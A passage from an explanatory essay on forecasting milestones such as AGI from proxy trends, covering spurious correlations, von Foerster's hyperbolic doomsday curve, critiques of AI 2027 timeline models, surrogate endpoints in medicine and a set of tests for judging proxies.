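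The parody uses real data, but its linking assumptions make it absurd. Applications to MATS measure how many people want to work on AI safety. They could grow for decades without AGI, or stop growing the month before it arrives. OpenAI decides when to release a model and whether to give it a new number, so the gaps between releases reflect its marketing as well as its research. Nobody would be left to write books about AI ending the world, and people also use the word "apocalypse" when they discuss films and the Bible.

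Translated, a translation company in Rome, made a similar argument in earnest in 2022. It had recorded how long professional translators took to correct each word of machine translation, and the time had fallen from about 3.5 seconds in 2015 to about 2 seconds. The company set its threshold at one second, about the time per word it takes to correct another professional's translation, and presented the trend as a way to anticipate the singularity. A straight line through the two figures reaches one second in about 2027. If the time instead falls by the same percentage each year, it reaches one second in about 2031.

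This forecast is much better than the parody's because its threshold was measured and has a clear meaning. It could reasonably date the arrival of machine translation that needs no more correction than a person's. To extend the forecast to the singularity, the company assumed that translation is so hard that solving it comes close to creating AGI. The editing times don't support that assumption, since a machine could translate a contract perfectly without being able to negotiate one.

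### Why unrelated series fit so well

Anything that grows by a steady percentage makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and any two sloping straight lines correlate perfectly. Applications to MATS would correlate almost perfectly with anything else that grew steadily over the same years, such as the number of electric cars on the road, so the correlation shows only that both numbers went up.

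The British statistician George Udny Yule studied this problem in *Why Do We Sometimes Get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?* (1926). Between 1866 and 1911, the share of marriages in England and Wales that took place in the Church of England fell, as did the death rate, and the correlation between the two was 0.95. Yule thought this correlation was nonsense, though he imagined an enthusiast attributing both declines to the progress of science.

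Standard significance tests assume that the observations are independent. But the death rate in 1890 was close to the rate in 1889, so 46 years of data contain far less evidence than 46 independent measurements would. Yule experimented with unrelated artificial series and found that when a rise in one year tended to follow a rise in the year before, the most common correlations between them were close to +1 or −1.

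Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, measured how badly the standard test fails on random walks, which Farmer and Lafond later used in their cost model. They generated two independent random walks of 50 values each, used one to "explain" the other, and tested whether the relation was significant at the 5% level. In 100 trials, a sound test would have found a relation about five times, but the standard test found one in about three-quarters of them. When they used five unrelated random walks to explain a sixth, the test found a relation in 96% of trials.

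Economists call such a result a spurious regression. Phillips (1986) proved in *Understanding Spurious Regressions in Econometrics* that collecting more data doesn't help, because the test goes wrong more often as the series get longer. Granger and Newbold found that the rate of false alarms fell to 8% when they tested the step-by-step changes in two random walks instead of their levels. They also warned that a close fit may be spurious if its errors stay on the same side of the line for long stretches.

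Two series can wander and still have a real connection. Murray's *A Drunk and Her Dog* (1994) describes a drunk who staggers out of a bar and a dog that roams without a leash. Neither path is predictable, but the drunk and the dog call to each other and close the gap when it grows too wide, so anyone who finds the drunk knows roughly where to look for the dog. Two drunks who had never met would drift apart. Economists call the drunk's and dog's paths cointegrated, meaning that some fixed combination of them, here the distance between the two, keeps returning to a stable level.

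Engle and Granger (1987) turned this idea into a test in *Co-Integration and Error Correction*. The analyst fits one series to the other and checks whether the leftover errors keep returning towards zero or drift away from it. A forecaster could use the test to check whether the computation used to train AI systems and their scores on a benchmark really move together.

The test can't check the most important link, the one between the proxy and the milestone, because an unprecedented milestone has no data series to compare with the proxy. The test also needs a long record, and many AI measures have a dozen data points or fewer. Even a clear pass might mean only that a third factor, such as investment, drives both series.

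### One published date out of many

A forecaster has to choose a proxy, a starting year for the trend, a threshold and a type of curve. Five proxies, four starting years, three thresholds and two curves make 120 possible forecasts. If their dates were spread evenly over the next century, about 12 would fall in any given decade. Someone who expects AGI in the 2030s could therefore find about a dozen forecasts that match that expectation and publish the neatest. The arithmetic would be correct, but readers would see only one trend and one threshold.

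This can happen without dishonesty. *The Garden of Forking Paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) points out that researchers who run only one analysis may still have chosen it in response to the data, because they would have chosen differently if the data had been different. A forecaster whose first proxy gives 2139 may sincerely decide that it was a poor proxy and try another. If that one gives 2034, there seems to be no reason to look for its faults. The parody's author openly drops GPT-4.1 and explains away the late date.

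The choice of period alone can greatly change a model's answer. Bradshaw (2026) fitted the same model of world population to two phases of its history. The earlier phase, when growth sped up as the population rose, gave a maximum of 2.5 billion people. The later phase, when growth slowed as the population rose, gave a population of 11.7 to 12.4 billion at some point between 2067 and 2076. Bradshaw interprets the lower number as what the Earth might be able to sustain, so the results don't contradict each other, but a reader who saw only one wouldn't know about the other.

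A margin of error is usually calculated as if the published analysis were the only one considered, so it leaves out the spread among the 120 dates. That spread may be much wider than the margin around any one date.

### Formulas that need no threshold

Critics can at least question a threshold when a forecaster states one. Some formulas supply a date without one.

Suppose that a quantity's percentage growth rate isn't constant, as it is in exponential growth, but rises in proportion to the quantity, so that a population of two billion grows twice as fast, in percentage terms, as a population of one billion. Then

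dN/dt = N² / C,

where N is the quantity, t is the year and C is a constant. The solution is a curve called a hyperbola:

N = C / (T − t).

As t approaches T, the denominator shrinks to zero and N goes to infinity. Each doubling takes half the remaining time. With 64 years to go, N doubles in 32 years, then in 16, then in 8, so infinitely many doublings fit before T. Mathematicians call T a finite-time singularity.

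To find T, the forecaster plots 1/N against time. Since 1/N = (T − t)/C, the points should lie on a straight line that slopes down to zero in year T. The date comes entirely from the fit, so the forecaster never has to say how many people, or how capable a machine, would count as the milestone.

Almost any rising series will produce a date. In the airline example, the best battery stored 125 watt-hours per kilogram in 2010 and 250 in 2025. The inverse fell from 0.008 to 0.004 in those 15 years. If it keeps falling in a straight line, it will reach zero in 2040, which would mean that batteries store infinite energy per kilogram. The forecaster's exponential trend passes through the same two points but gives 500 watt-hours per kilogram in 2040. Two points aren't enough to tell which curve is right, and both curves may fit even a long record well until shortly before T.

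No real battery can hold infinite energy, so if the curve has been accurate so far, it must stop being accurate by T. That can be worth knowing, but nobody can tell from T what will happen instead, or how long before T the curve will stop being accurate.

### Friday 13 November 2026

The physicist Heinz von Foerster and his co-authors Mora and Amiot applied this formula to world population in *Doomsday* (1960). They accepted that fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply more slowly as the bottle fills, because the flies compete for food. But they argued that people can communicate and form coalitions against nature, so a larger population might overcome its problems faster and therefore grow faster.

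They collected 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ and fitted a slightly more general formula, N = C / (T − t)^k. The best fit had k = 0.99, almost exactly the simple hyperbola (k = 1), and the estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. T came out at 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years.

Readers can get close to this date with two round figures. World population was about 1.65 billion in 1900 and 3.02 billion in 1960. The inverses of these numbers are 0.606 and 0.331, a fall of 0.275 in 60 years. At that rate, the inverse reaches zero after another 72 years, in 2032.

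The decimal .87 corresponds to mid-November, and von Foerster's birthday was 13 November, which falls on a Friday in 2026. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, calls the choice of day a joke. The margin of error in von Foerster's paper put doomsday anywhere between 2021 and 2032.

The paper also had a serious purpose. It warned that people would not starve but be "squeezed to death", and proposed a "peoplo-stat" to hold the population steady, which at the time would have meant halving the birth rate to just over two children per family. Time magazine reported that von Foerster didn't believe in the infinite crowd and used the equation to get attention. The historian Alan MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, finds his intentions harder to read. Von Foerster had trained as a magician and never publicly dropped the act. When the journal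 Science sent him a reply it planned to print, he wrote a withering rebuttal, then had to revise it hurriedly after learning that the reply was a joke.

Mathematicians and demographers called the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). Yet for decades the curve predicted population growth better than the experts did. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) reports that the economist Javier Birchenall found that it beat conventional projections, which kept underestimating growth in the 1960s and 1970s. *Papers on World Population*, a list of follow-up work by the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby, includes his own 1987 article "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

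The population fell below the curve in about 1993. By 2020, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026), the formula gave a population of more than 25 billion, about three times the actual number.

Population growth stopped following the hyperbola 30 years before the totals showed it. On the hyperbola, the yearly growth rate is roughly 1/(T − t), so it has to keep rising, from about 1.5% in 1960 to 2.7% in 1990. The actual rate peaked at about 2.3% in 1963 and then declined. Growth in the 1960s was faster than the formula required, so the population moved ahead of the curve, and the slowdown didn't erase that lead until the 1990s. In Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says of von Foerster, "He got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right." A plot of the growth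 rate instead of the total could have shown the change by the 1970s.

### What later fits did to the date

Yakovenko fitted the curve again with data up to 2023. The figures from 1700 to 2000 gave a singularity in 2030, close to the original date. The figures from 10,000 BCE to 1700, fitted with the same type of formula, gave 3130. Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

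This undermines the claim by von Foerster and colleagues in 1960 that Elizabeth I, who died in 1603, could have predicted doomsday to within 110 years from the evidence of her time. On Yakovenko's fit to the data up to 1700, she would have been wrong by about 1,100 years. Extrapolating from other periods produces errors in the opposite direction. Birchenall calculates that someone in 200 BCE who projected the growth of the Neolithic period would have expected the population to reach its present size by the year 1000.

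The date also depends on the exponent k. The physics blog post *End of the world in 2026?* finds that a curve with k = 1.17, which reaches infinity in about 2100, also fits reasonably well. In 2001, Johansen and Sornette tried singularities in 2030, 2040 and 2050 and got exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. A later date with a larger exponent makes nearly the same curve over the years with data, so the original margin of 5.5 years was probably too narrow.

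Since the population can't become infinite, Yakovenko replaced T − t in the formula with √((T − t)² + τ²), where τ is 32 years. The new term never reaches zero, so the population peaks at T instead of becoming infinite. The new curve follows the slowdown since 2000 well and puts the peak at 8.23 billion in 2030. It then predicts a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062, while the United Nations expects the population to keep growing until the mid-2080s.

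Yakovenko's predicted decline comes from the formula more than from the data. Squaring T − t makes the curve symmetrical, so the population has to fall after 2030 exactly as it rose before. He fitted the curve without any measurements of a falling world population. The predicted peak already looks doubtful, because Popular Science puts the population in October 2026 at about 8.3 billion, slightly above Yakovenko's maximum, though he used World Bank figures, which run a little lower than the UN's. He acknowledges that the peak may come a decade or two late.

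Friday 13 November 2026 has now passed. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026) reports that researchers marked the day with a conference in Vienna on the end of the world. Birchenall has offered a replacement date. By extending Japan's population decline to the whole planet, he calculates that the Earth will be empty of people on Tuesday 5 May 3108.

He was joking too, but people can easily repeat a date without the warning that came with it. Textbooks on genetics, ecology and demography cited the 1960 equation for years, usually at face value. More recently, two physicists revisited the doomsday scenario with a new model. Gizmodo ran the headline *The Global Population Could Crash by 2064, New Model Suggests*, although one of the physicists, Alessio Zaccone, had stressed that the scenario was only an illustration and "not a forecast".

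### The same curve applied to AI

In February 2026, Cam Pedersen published *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a half-serious essay that fits hyperbolas to five measures of AI progress: scores on a general-knowledge test, the amount of text a model can process per dollar, the time between major releases, the share of code written by an AI assistant, and the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI.

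Pedersen first looked for one date that would suit all five measures. The fit kept improving as the date moved further into the future, because a hyperbola with a very distant singularity is almost a straight line, and straight lines fitted most of the data well. The "best" date was therefore whatever limit Pedersen set for the search. Pedersen then kept only measures that fitted best at some finite date, which left just the count of papers. Its best fit gave a singularity date specified to the millisecond, on a Tuesday in 2034.

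The essay acknowledges that there is no date without the paper count, and that removing any other measure changes nothing. The code measure has only two data points, so a curve with two adjustable numbers will always fit it perfectly. After a reader found mistakes in three of the test scores, Pedersen corrected them and got the same date to the millisecond. The essay concludes that AI is improving steadily while people's excitement about it accelerates.

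The exercise uses a formula to produce dates and discards every series that doesn't yield a date. Anyone who did this with enough measures would eventually find one that curved, even if only by chance. The milliseconds come from the computer's arithmetic and are not evidence of how well the data determine the year.

After METR measured GPT-5 in 2025, a forecaster made a more serious attempt, fitting the formula H = C / (T − t)^q to METR's time horizons and reporting that it matched them much better than an exponential did. The exponent q determines how abruptly the curve rises, and each value gave a different date.

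| Exponent q | Time horizon becomes infinite |
|---|---|
| 1 | November 2025 |
| 2 | May 2026 |
| 3 | November 2026 |
| 4 | May 2027 |
| 5 | December 2027 |

The fit kept improving up to an exponent of q = 40, so the data alone could not determine the date. The forecaster ruled out exponents above 3, partly because exponents of this kind are usually small in physics. That choice removed every date after 2026. The dates for q = 1 and q = 2 have since passed, but no AI can complete tasks of unlimited length.

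Another writer checked the code and found that the comparison was unfair. The forecaster had fitted the hyperbola to the time horizons themselves, but the exponential to their logarithms. In a fit to logarithms, a 50% error counts the same whether the true horizon is two minutes or two hours. In a fit to the raw figures, an error of an hour counts far more than an error of a minute, so the curve follows the latest and longest horizons most closely. The forecaster then judged both curves by their errors on the raw figures, which favoured the hyperbola.

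On that measure, the hyperbola with q = 2 had a total squared error of 0.21, against 1.29 for the exponential. When the critic fitted both curves to the raw figures, the exponential's error fell to 0.11, about half the hyperbola's. The exponential also fit better when he fitted both to logarithms. The forecaster agreed and added a correction to the original post.

The critic also tried a curve that grows faster than an exponential and an S-shaped curve that levels off. Both matched the data about as well as the exponential did, so the correction doesn't prove that growth is exponential. These curves lead to very different predictions, and a forecaster could not tell from the record up to GPT-5 which to expect.

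### When each doubling is shorter than the last

The AI Futures Project used a gentler version of the same idea in one of the models behind *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025. In that model, time horizons could grow superexponentially, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes D months, the next takes 0.9 × D, then 0.81 × D, and so on. Infinitely many doublings take a total of D / 0.1, or 10 × D, months. A first doubling of four months therefore leads to an infinite time horizon after 40 months.

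The table compares this with a constant doubling time, starting from a time horizon of one hour.

| Time horizon to reach | Constant four-month doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 30 months | 22 months |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 44 months | 27 months |
| 1,000 working years | 84 months | 36 months |
| Infinite | Never | 40 months |

*Arithmetic from the two formulas.*

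If each doubling takes less time than the last, the choice of threshold makes little difference, since the trend reaches 1,000 years of work only nine months after one year of work. The starting point matters almost as little. If today's AI could manage only one-second tasks instead of one-hour tasks, the constant trend would reach one working year almost four years later, but the superexponential trend would reach it only nine months later.

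The pseudonymous physicist titotal made this one of the main objections in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). A forecast of AI progress should change considerably if AI turns out to be thousands of times less capable than the forecaster thought. titotal also extended the curve backwards, found that it did not match METR's earlier measurements, and considered the arguments for using it too weak.

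Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind the model, accepted several of titotal's criticisms in a published reply and corrected the model, but still thought superexponential growth was plausible. The group argues that going from one-month to two-month tasks may require fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. It also argues that if AI can eventually do any job a person can, however long the job takes, its time horizon must become unlimited at some finite date, which cannot happen under exponential growth.

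These are reasonable grounds for expecting doublings to get shorter, and they give the curve a better basis than a close fit alone would. But they don't establish how much shorter each doubling will be. If each takes 5% less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after 80 months instead of 40, and if each takes 20% less, after 20 months. The date depends mostly on this percentage, which a short, noisy record of time horizons can't determine.

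## Tests that separate a meaningful proxy from a coincidence

The parody that predicted when AGI would arrive from the number of applications to a training programme used the same arithmetic as serious forecasts, so checking the arithmetic can't tell a good proxy from a bad one. Seven tests can help, and they work best in the order given here because the early ones need little more than careful thought and can rule out a proxy before anyone spends months collecting data.

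### Mechanism: what leads from the proxy to the milestone?

The forecaster starts by writing out each step in the causal path from the proxy to the milestone, along with whatever else that step requires. In the airline's case, better cells make a lighter battery, a lighter battery lets the aircraft carry enough energy for the crossing, regulators certify the aircraft, and an airline buys it and sells tickets. Physics explains the first two steps, while the others depend on regulators and airlines, but the forecaster can find out what they will require, such as a battery that survives thousands of flights.

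A proxy fails if nobody can fill in one of the causal steps, or if the causation runs the other way. People apply to MATS because AI is advancing, so the applications are mostly a result of progress rather than a cause of it. A shared cause is harder to notice. Attendance at conferences on electric flight might rise with battery performance for years because the same investors pay for both. Attendance would stop being a guide to battery performance once those investors stopped funding conferences.

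If the path holds up, the forecaster still has to work out whether the milestone could happen while the proxy is still below the threshold, and whether the proxy could reach the threshold without the milestone having happened. The answers determine what kind of date the forecast can give.

| The threshold is | The crossing date is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary but not sufficient | The earliest possible date | Ignition, for most designs of fusion plant |
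| Sufficient but not necessary | The latest date | A million qubits for breaking RSA-2048, if Gidney's design works as calculated |
| Both | The date itself | 1,000 watt-hours per kilogram, if the airline's engineers are right and nothing else delays the flight |
| Neither | No limit in either direction | The brain's computing speed, for AGI |

The main limit of this test is that people can invent a causal story for almost any pair of trends. A story deserves more trust if it makes a prediction that could fail. For example, if battery weight is the main constraint on electric aircraft, the range of existing ones should have grown roughly in step with the energy their batteries store per kilogram. Even then, a story that most experts believe can be wrong, as doctors treating heart patients discovered in the 1980s.

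### Intervention: would raising the proxy bring the milestone nearer?

One test is whether a rich person who cared only about raising the proxy as cheaply as possible could do so without bringing the milestone closer. For example, a battery company could reach 1,000 watt-hours per kilogram with a cell that works only once, and an AI developer could raise a test score by training a system on the questions.

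Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it to control something. He was writing about the money supply, but people now apply Goodhart's law to any measure that becomes less reliable once it is a target. Sarma and colleagues describe AI benchmarks losing value in this way as developers optimise for them and test questions leak into training data. They recommend keeping some test questions under strict access controls and adding new ones every month.

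A proxy can fail this test and still be useful if nobody interferes with it. Pushing a barometer's needle down doesn't bring rain, but a falling needle is still a good sign of it. The forecaster needs to ask who could raise the proxy directly, how easily, and what they would gain. A benchmark that appears in every company's advertising is much more likely to be manipulated than one that few people have heard of.

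Medicine has the best evidence on what happens when people act on a proxy. Testing whether a drug prevents deaths may take many years and thousands of patients, so researchers often use a surrogate endpoint, a quick measurement that stands in for the outcome that matters. They might measure blood pressure instead of strokes, or tumour shrinkage instead of survival time.

One surrogate was the number of extra heartbeats in people who had survived a heart attack. In *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (1996), Fleming and DeMets explain that these extra beats were associated with an almost fourfold higher risk of death from heart problems. A causal link was also plausible, because an extra beat can trigger a fatal loss of rhythm. Three new drugs suppressed the extra beats, and US regulators approved them for patients with severe or life-threatening cases. More than 200,000 Americans a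 year eventually took them, though nobody had tested in a trial whether they helped patients live longer.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial recruited heart-attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour but few or no symptoms. Each patient first tried the drugs while a portable recorder monitored their heart. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 patients had entered by March of that year, and one of the drugs had suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them. Only these patients went on to the main part of the trial, where researchers randomly gave them a drug or a placebo.

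This design made the trial an unusually direct test of intervention, because the researchers already knew they could improve the surrogate in every participant. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking matching placebos. The researchers stopped giving patients the two drugs. Journal Watch reported a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 people treated. The researchers could not explain how the drugs had killed patients.

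Other surrogates have failed in similar ways. Fleming and DeMets cite a combined analysis of six trials of quinidine, another heart drug. After a year, half the patients who took it still had a normal rhythm, compared with a quarter of those who didn't, but the patients who took it died at a higher rate (2.9% versus 0.8%).

Extra heartbeats were a sign of danger in untreated patients, but they became misleading when doctors used drugs to suppress them. Goodhart's law can therefore apply even when everyone acting on the measure wants the right outcome.

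Philosophers of medicine often use the trial to argue that doctors should trust statistical evidence over a plausible mechanism. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* discusses Holman's reply that the trial is mainly a case of drug companies biasing the evidence and doesn't justify a general preference for statistical evidence. Either way, a forecaster should be more careful with a causal story when the people promoting it profit from the proxy.

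For most technological milestones, nobody can run such a trial. The forecaster has to imagine the intervention or look for cases where the proxy rose for an unusual reason. IBM's processor with 1,121 physical qubits is an example, since the company ended up preferring a much smaller chip.

### Completeness: does the proxy capture the routes to the milestone?

A proxy can also mislead when some of the progress towards the milestone, or some of the setbacks, happen by a route the proxy doesn't measure. *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989) is the standard account of this problem. It proposes that a measurement should count as a surrogate only if testing whether a treatment affects the measurement is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true outcome.

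He turned this definition into conditions that researchers could check. In slightly simplified notation, let λ(t) be the death rate at time t among patients who are still alive, S the record of the surrogate up to that time, and x the treatment. The most demanding condition is that the surrogate captures the whole effect of the treatment:

λ(t; S, x) = λ(t; S).

In words, among patients with the same surrogate record, those on one treatment die at the same rate as those on another. The surrogate must also help to predict death, so that knowing the record changes the expected death rate:

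λ(t; S) ≠ λ(t).

Finally, when a treatment changes the surrogate, the change must affect the average risk of death instead of cancelling out across patients:

E[λ(t; S) | x] ≠ E[λ(t; S)],

where E is the average over the patients' surrogate records.

Extra heartbeats predicted death, and the drugs reduced them. If that had been the drugs' only effect on survival, patients taking them would have died less often. They did not, so the drugs must also have affected survival in a way that the count of extra beats did not measure.

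A treatment can improve a surrogate, such as cholesterol, and still affect the outcome in ways the surrogate doesn't measure. Fleming and DeMets describe an analysis of 50 trials of diets and drugs that lowered cholesterol by an average of 10%. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and total deaths rose by 1%. In a later trial, simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25% and total deaths by 30%. Judging treatments by cholesterol alone would therefore have been right for simvastatin but wrong for the earlier treatments as a group.

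Prentice had expected this, and defined a surrogate only in relation to the treatments being compared. Smoking records might help compare two educational programmes against lung cancer, but they would be useless for comparing two drugs meant to prevent the disease directly. He was "somewhat pessimistic" about the idea. In one large trial, patients had reduced their blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol without the expected fall in deaths from heart disease. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a guide for trial designers, still calls his criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

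Adding a second measurement can sometimes help. Prentice considered using a diagnosis of advanced breast cancer as a surrogate for death in trials of screening. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that cancers outside it rarely kill, but narrow enough that once a woman has such a diagnosis, earlier screening makes no difference to her chances of survival. There may be no single cut-off that satisfies both conditions, so he suggested also recording whether any cancer remained or came back after treatment. Forecasters do something similar when they record a quantum computer's error rate as well as its number of qubits.

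A technological milestone happens only once and has no treatment groups, so nobody can estimate a death rate or test these equations. But we can turn the condition that the surrogate captures everything into a question. If the proxy had the same value in two possible worlds, what could make the milestone arrive earlier in one of them? For the airline, lighter airframes would bring the flight forward, and a slow regulator would delay it. For an AI forecast based on training computation, the answers include better algorithms and extra computation when people use the system.

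Prentice's warning about different treatments also applies here. A proxy may track usefulness well while companies improve their products in one way, but poorly once they find another. Forecasters who have measured the past link between the proxy and usefulness should check that the proxy is still rising for the same reasons.

Smaller tasks can partly replace the missing trials. If two AI systems have the same score but one helps its users far more than the other, the score leaves out something important, and the forecaster can learn this long before AGI exists. Such comparisons can reveal routes to the outcome that the score misses, but they can't show that it captures all of them. Fleming and DeMets set out to document failures, so we can't use their examples to estimate how often surrogates fail. The examples show that a surrogate can fail even with a plausible mechanism and good data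 on thousands of patients, which is more evidence than most technology forecasters have.

### Information: is a crossing more likely when the milestone is near?

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that a milestone will happen within five years, and wants to know what to conclude if the proxy crosses some threshold next year. The forecaster estimates a 0.9 chance of a crossing if the milestone is near and a 0.3 chance if it isn't. In 100 possible worlds, the milestone is near in 20, and the proxy crosses in 18 of those. It is not near in the other 80, and the proxy crosses in 24 of those. So if the proxy does cross, the chance that the milestone is near is

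18 / (18 + 24) = 43%.

Now suppose that the chance of a crossing is 0.85 even when the milestone is not near. The proxy then crosses in 68 of those 80 worlds, and the probability that the milestone is near rises only to 18 / (18 + 68), or 21%. A crossing is very likely in both examples when the milestone is near, so a forecaster must compare the proxies by their likelihood ratios. This ratio is the chance of a crossing when the milestone is near divided by the chance when it is not. It is 3 in the first example and less than 1.06 in the second.

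The forecaster should also ask how the forecast would change if the proxy did not cross its threshold. The probability would fall from 20% to about 3% in the first example and to 14% in the second. The second proxy would therefore change the forecast more by failing to cross than by crossing, but it has only a 14% chance of failing.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute used this idea in *Conditional Trees* (2024) to rank possible warning signs by how much each would change people's estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, asking for events that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change that estimate. They turned the answers into 75 questions with clear criteria.

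Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if it happened. They spent about a minute on each question in the first round, then about 20 minutes on each question in a shorter list. The researchers scored a question by the percentage of a person's uncertainty about extinction that the answer would remove on average. On this measure, the proxy with chances of 0.9 and 0.3 scores 25%, and the one with 0.9 and 0.85 scores 0.4%.

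For comparison, the superforecasters also rated ten of the most popular AI questions from forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison scored higher than all ten.

| Event | Where the question came from | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world responds ineffectively | Interviews | 6.34% |
| By 2030, AI systems stop many people from voting, travelling or using their money | Interviews | 3.55% |
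| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% |
| An AI passes a particular Turing test before 2030 | Platforms | 0.27% |
| Machines match human intelligence before 2040 | Platforms | 0.14% |

*Average scores from superforecasters, from McCaslin and colleagues.*

Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). Among later questions the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant. A question can be uncertain without being useful. The superforecasters gave an AI a 43% chance of passing the Turing test by 2030, but a pass would hardly have changed how likely they thought extinction was.

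The ranking of individual questions is much less reliable than the comparison between the two groups. No difference between single questions was statistically significant. The high score for AI systems that restrict people's rights came mainly from one superforecaster, who gave the event only a 0.5% chance but thought it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. The other seven thought the event was more likely, and most of them changed their extinction estimates much less.

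The scores also depend on what people already believe. McCaslin and colleagues asked some of the same questions of experts who were worried about AI. Four of these experts rated the question about machines matching human intelligence, and for them the answer would remove about 4% of the uncertainty, about 30 times as much as for the superforecasters.

The study was about extinction, so a forecaster can't use its ranking to choose the best proxy for dating a technology. It also measured how much people expected to change their minds, and nobody will know whether they actually do until the questions start to resolve. But the method would work just as well for a date if the forecaster replaced extinction with "the milestone happens by 2035" and asked several people for their estimates.

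A good proxy can score badly on this test because its progress is predictable. If everyone is sure that batteries will pass 500 watt-hours per kilogram in 2040, seeing it happen that year won't change their forecasts, which already assume it. The forecaster should then ask about a surprise, such as batteries reaching that level five years early.

### Placebo: does an irrelevant proxy give an equally good date?

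Just as doctors compare a new drug with a placebo, a forecaster can compare a proxy with several series that grew over the same years but have nothing to do with the milestone. The forecaster puts each series through the same steps as the proxy, with the same freedom to choose a starting year and a curve. If many of the unrelated series give a believable date, a believable date from the proxy is no evidence that it works.

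The same test works for thresholds. By a common estimate, the Earth has about 5 × 10³⁰ bacteria and similar cells. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020. If effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year since then, it will match that number about seven and a half years after GPT-3, around the end of 2027, which many people would find a reasonable date for AGI.

The date an anchor produces is not evidence for the anchor. Support has to come from the mechanism or from other evidence about the link, and the brain may still have more of that support as an anchor for AGI than bacteria do.

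Forecasters can easily make this test too lenient by choosing placebos that are bound to give silly dates. It is better to draw up the list before calculating anything, or to let a critic choose it. A placebo may also share a cause with the milestone, as conference attendance did with batteries, and then its success doesn't count against the real proxy.

### Perturbation: how far does the date move?

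Every forecast includes choices that another careful person might have made differently. The forecaster should vary each one within reason, recalculate, and record every result, including the inconvenient ones.

The original calculation used only the battery figures for 2010 and 2025. Suppose the airline's forecaster also has battery records of 150 watt-hours per kilogram for 2015 and 200 for 2020.

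| What changes | Date |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2055 |
| Energy in joules instead of watt-hours | 2055 |
| Weight of the finished pack instead of the cells (75 in 2010, 175 in 2025, 800 needed) | 2052 |
| Trend starts in 2015 | 2052 |
| Trend starts in 2020 | 2056 |
| Leave out the 2025 record, in case it was a laboratory prototype | 2054 |
| Threshold of 800 | 2050 |
| Threshold of 1,200 | 2059 |
| Straight line instead of exponential growth | 2115 |

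*All figures are invented. Each trend runs through the first and last records used.*

Converting watt-hours to joules must not change the estimated date, because only the unit differs. If the date does change, the method contains a mistake. Measuring finished packs instead of cells can legitimately change the date, because casings and cooling systems may improve at a different rate than cells.

Most of the choices move the date by five years or less, but replacing the exponential with a straight line moves it by 60. The straight line misses the 2015 record by about 17 watt-hours per kilogram and the exponential by about 7, which is too small a difference to choose between them with only four records. The forecaster needs some other reason to expect exponential growth, such as a long history of it in similar technologies. Without one, publishing a range of "2050 to 2059" would be misleading.

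Changing one assumption at a time can hide larger shifts in the estimated date. Starting the trend in 2015 and lowering the threshold to 800 gives 2048, while starting it in 2020 and raising the threshold to 1,200 gives 2060.

A forecast date can also move too little when the inputs change. In the *AI 2027* model with shrinking doubling times, the present level of AI hardly affected the date. A forecaster should decide in advance which changes ought to move the date, and be suspicious if they don't.

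A date may be meaningless even if it moves by the right amounts, because every row of the table is based on the assumption that the flight will happen once batteries are good enough.

### Backtest: would the method have worked before?

To run a backtest, the forecaster picks an earlier year, applies the same method using only data up to that year, and compares the forecast with what happened. Farmer and Lafond did this with technology costs.

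That checks only the trend. To check the link to the milestone, the forecaster needs a similar milestone that has already happened. In 2020, for example, Europe's aviation regulator certified its first fully electric aeroplane, a two-seat trainer. The airline's forecaster could take the battery data up to 2010, ask an engineer how much energy such a trainer needs, and see what date the method gives. A result of 2018 would be encouraging. A result of 2035 would suggest that the threshold or the trend was badly wrong, and a result of 2011 would suggest that the method had missed some obstacle.

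One success proves little, since a bad method will sometimes be right by chance. The forecaster should test the proxy on several past milestones, alongside the placebo proxies. If an irrelevant series dates the milestones just as accurately, the forecaster has not yet shown that the real proxy adds anything.

The greatest difficulty in testing a proxy on past milestones is hiding what happened afterwards from the forecaster. A forecaster today knows that batteries kept improving and which other technologies failed, and may choose the proxy and the milestones accordingly. It helps if someone else chooses the milestones and the forecaster fixes the method before seeing them. A good record is also less reassuring when the future milestone differs greatly from the past ones. For example, a proxy that correctly dated a two-seat electric trainer may not work for an electric aircraft that has to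 cross an ocean.

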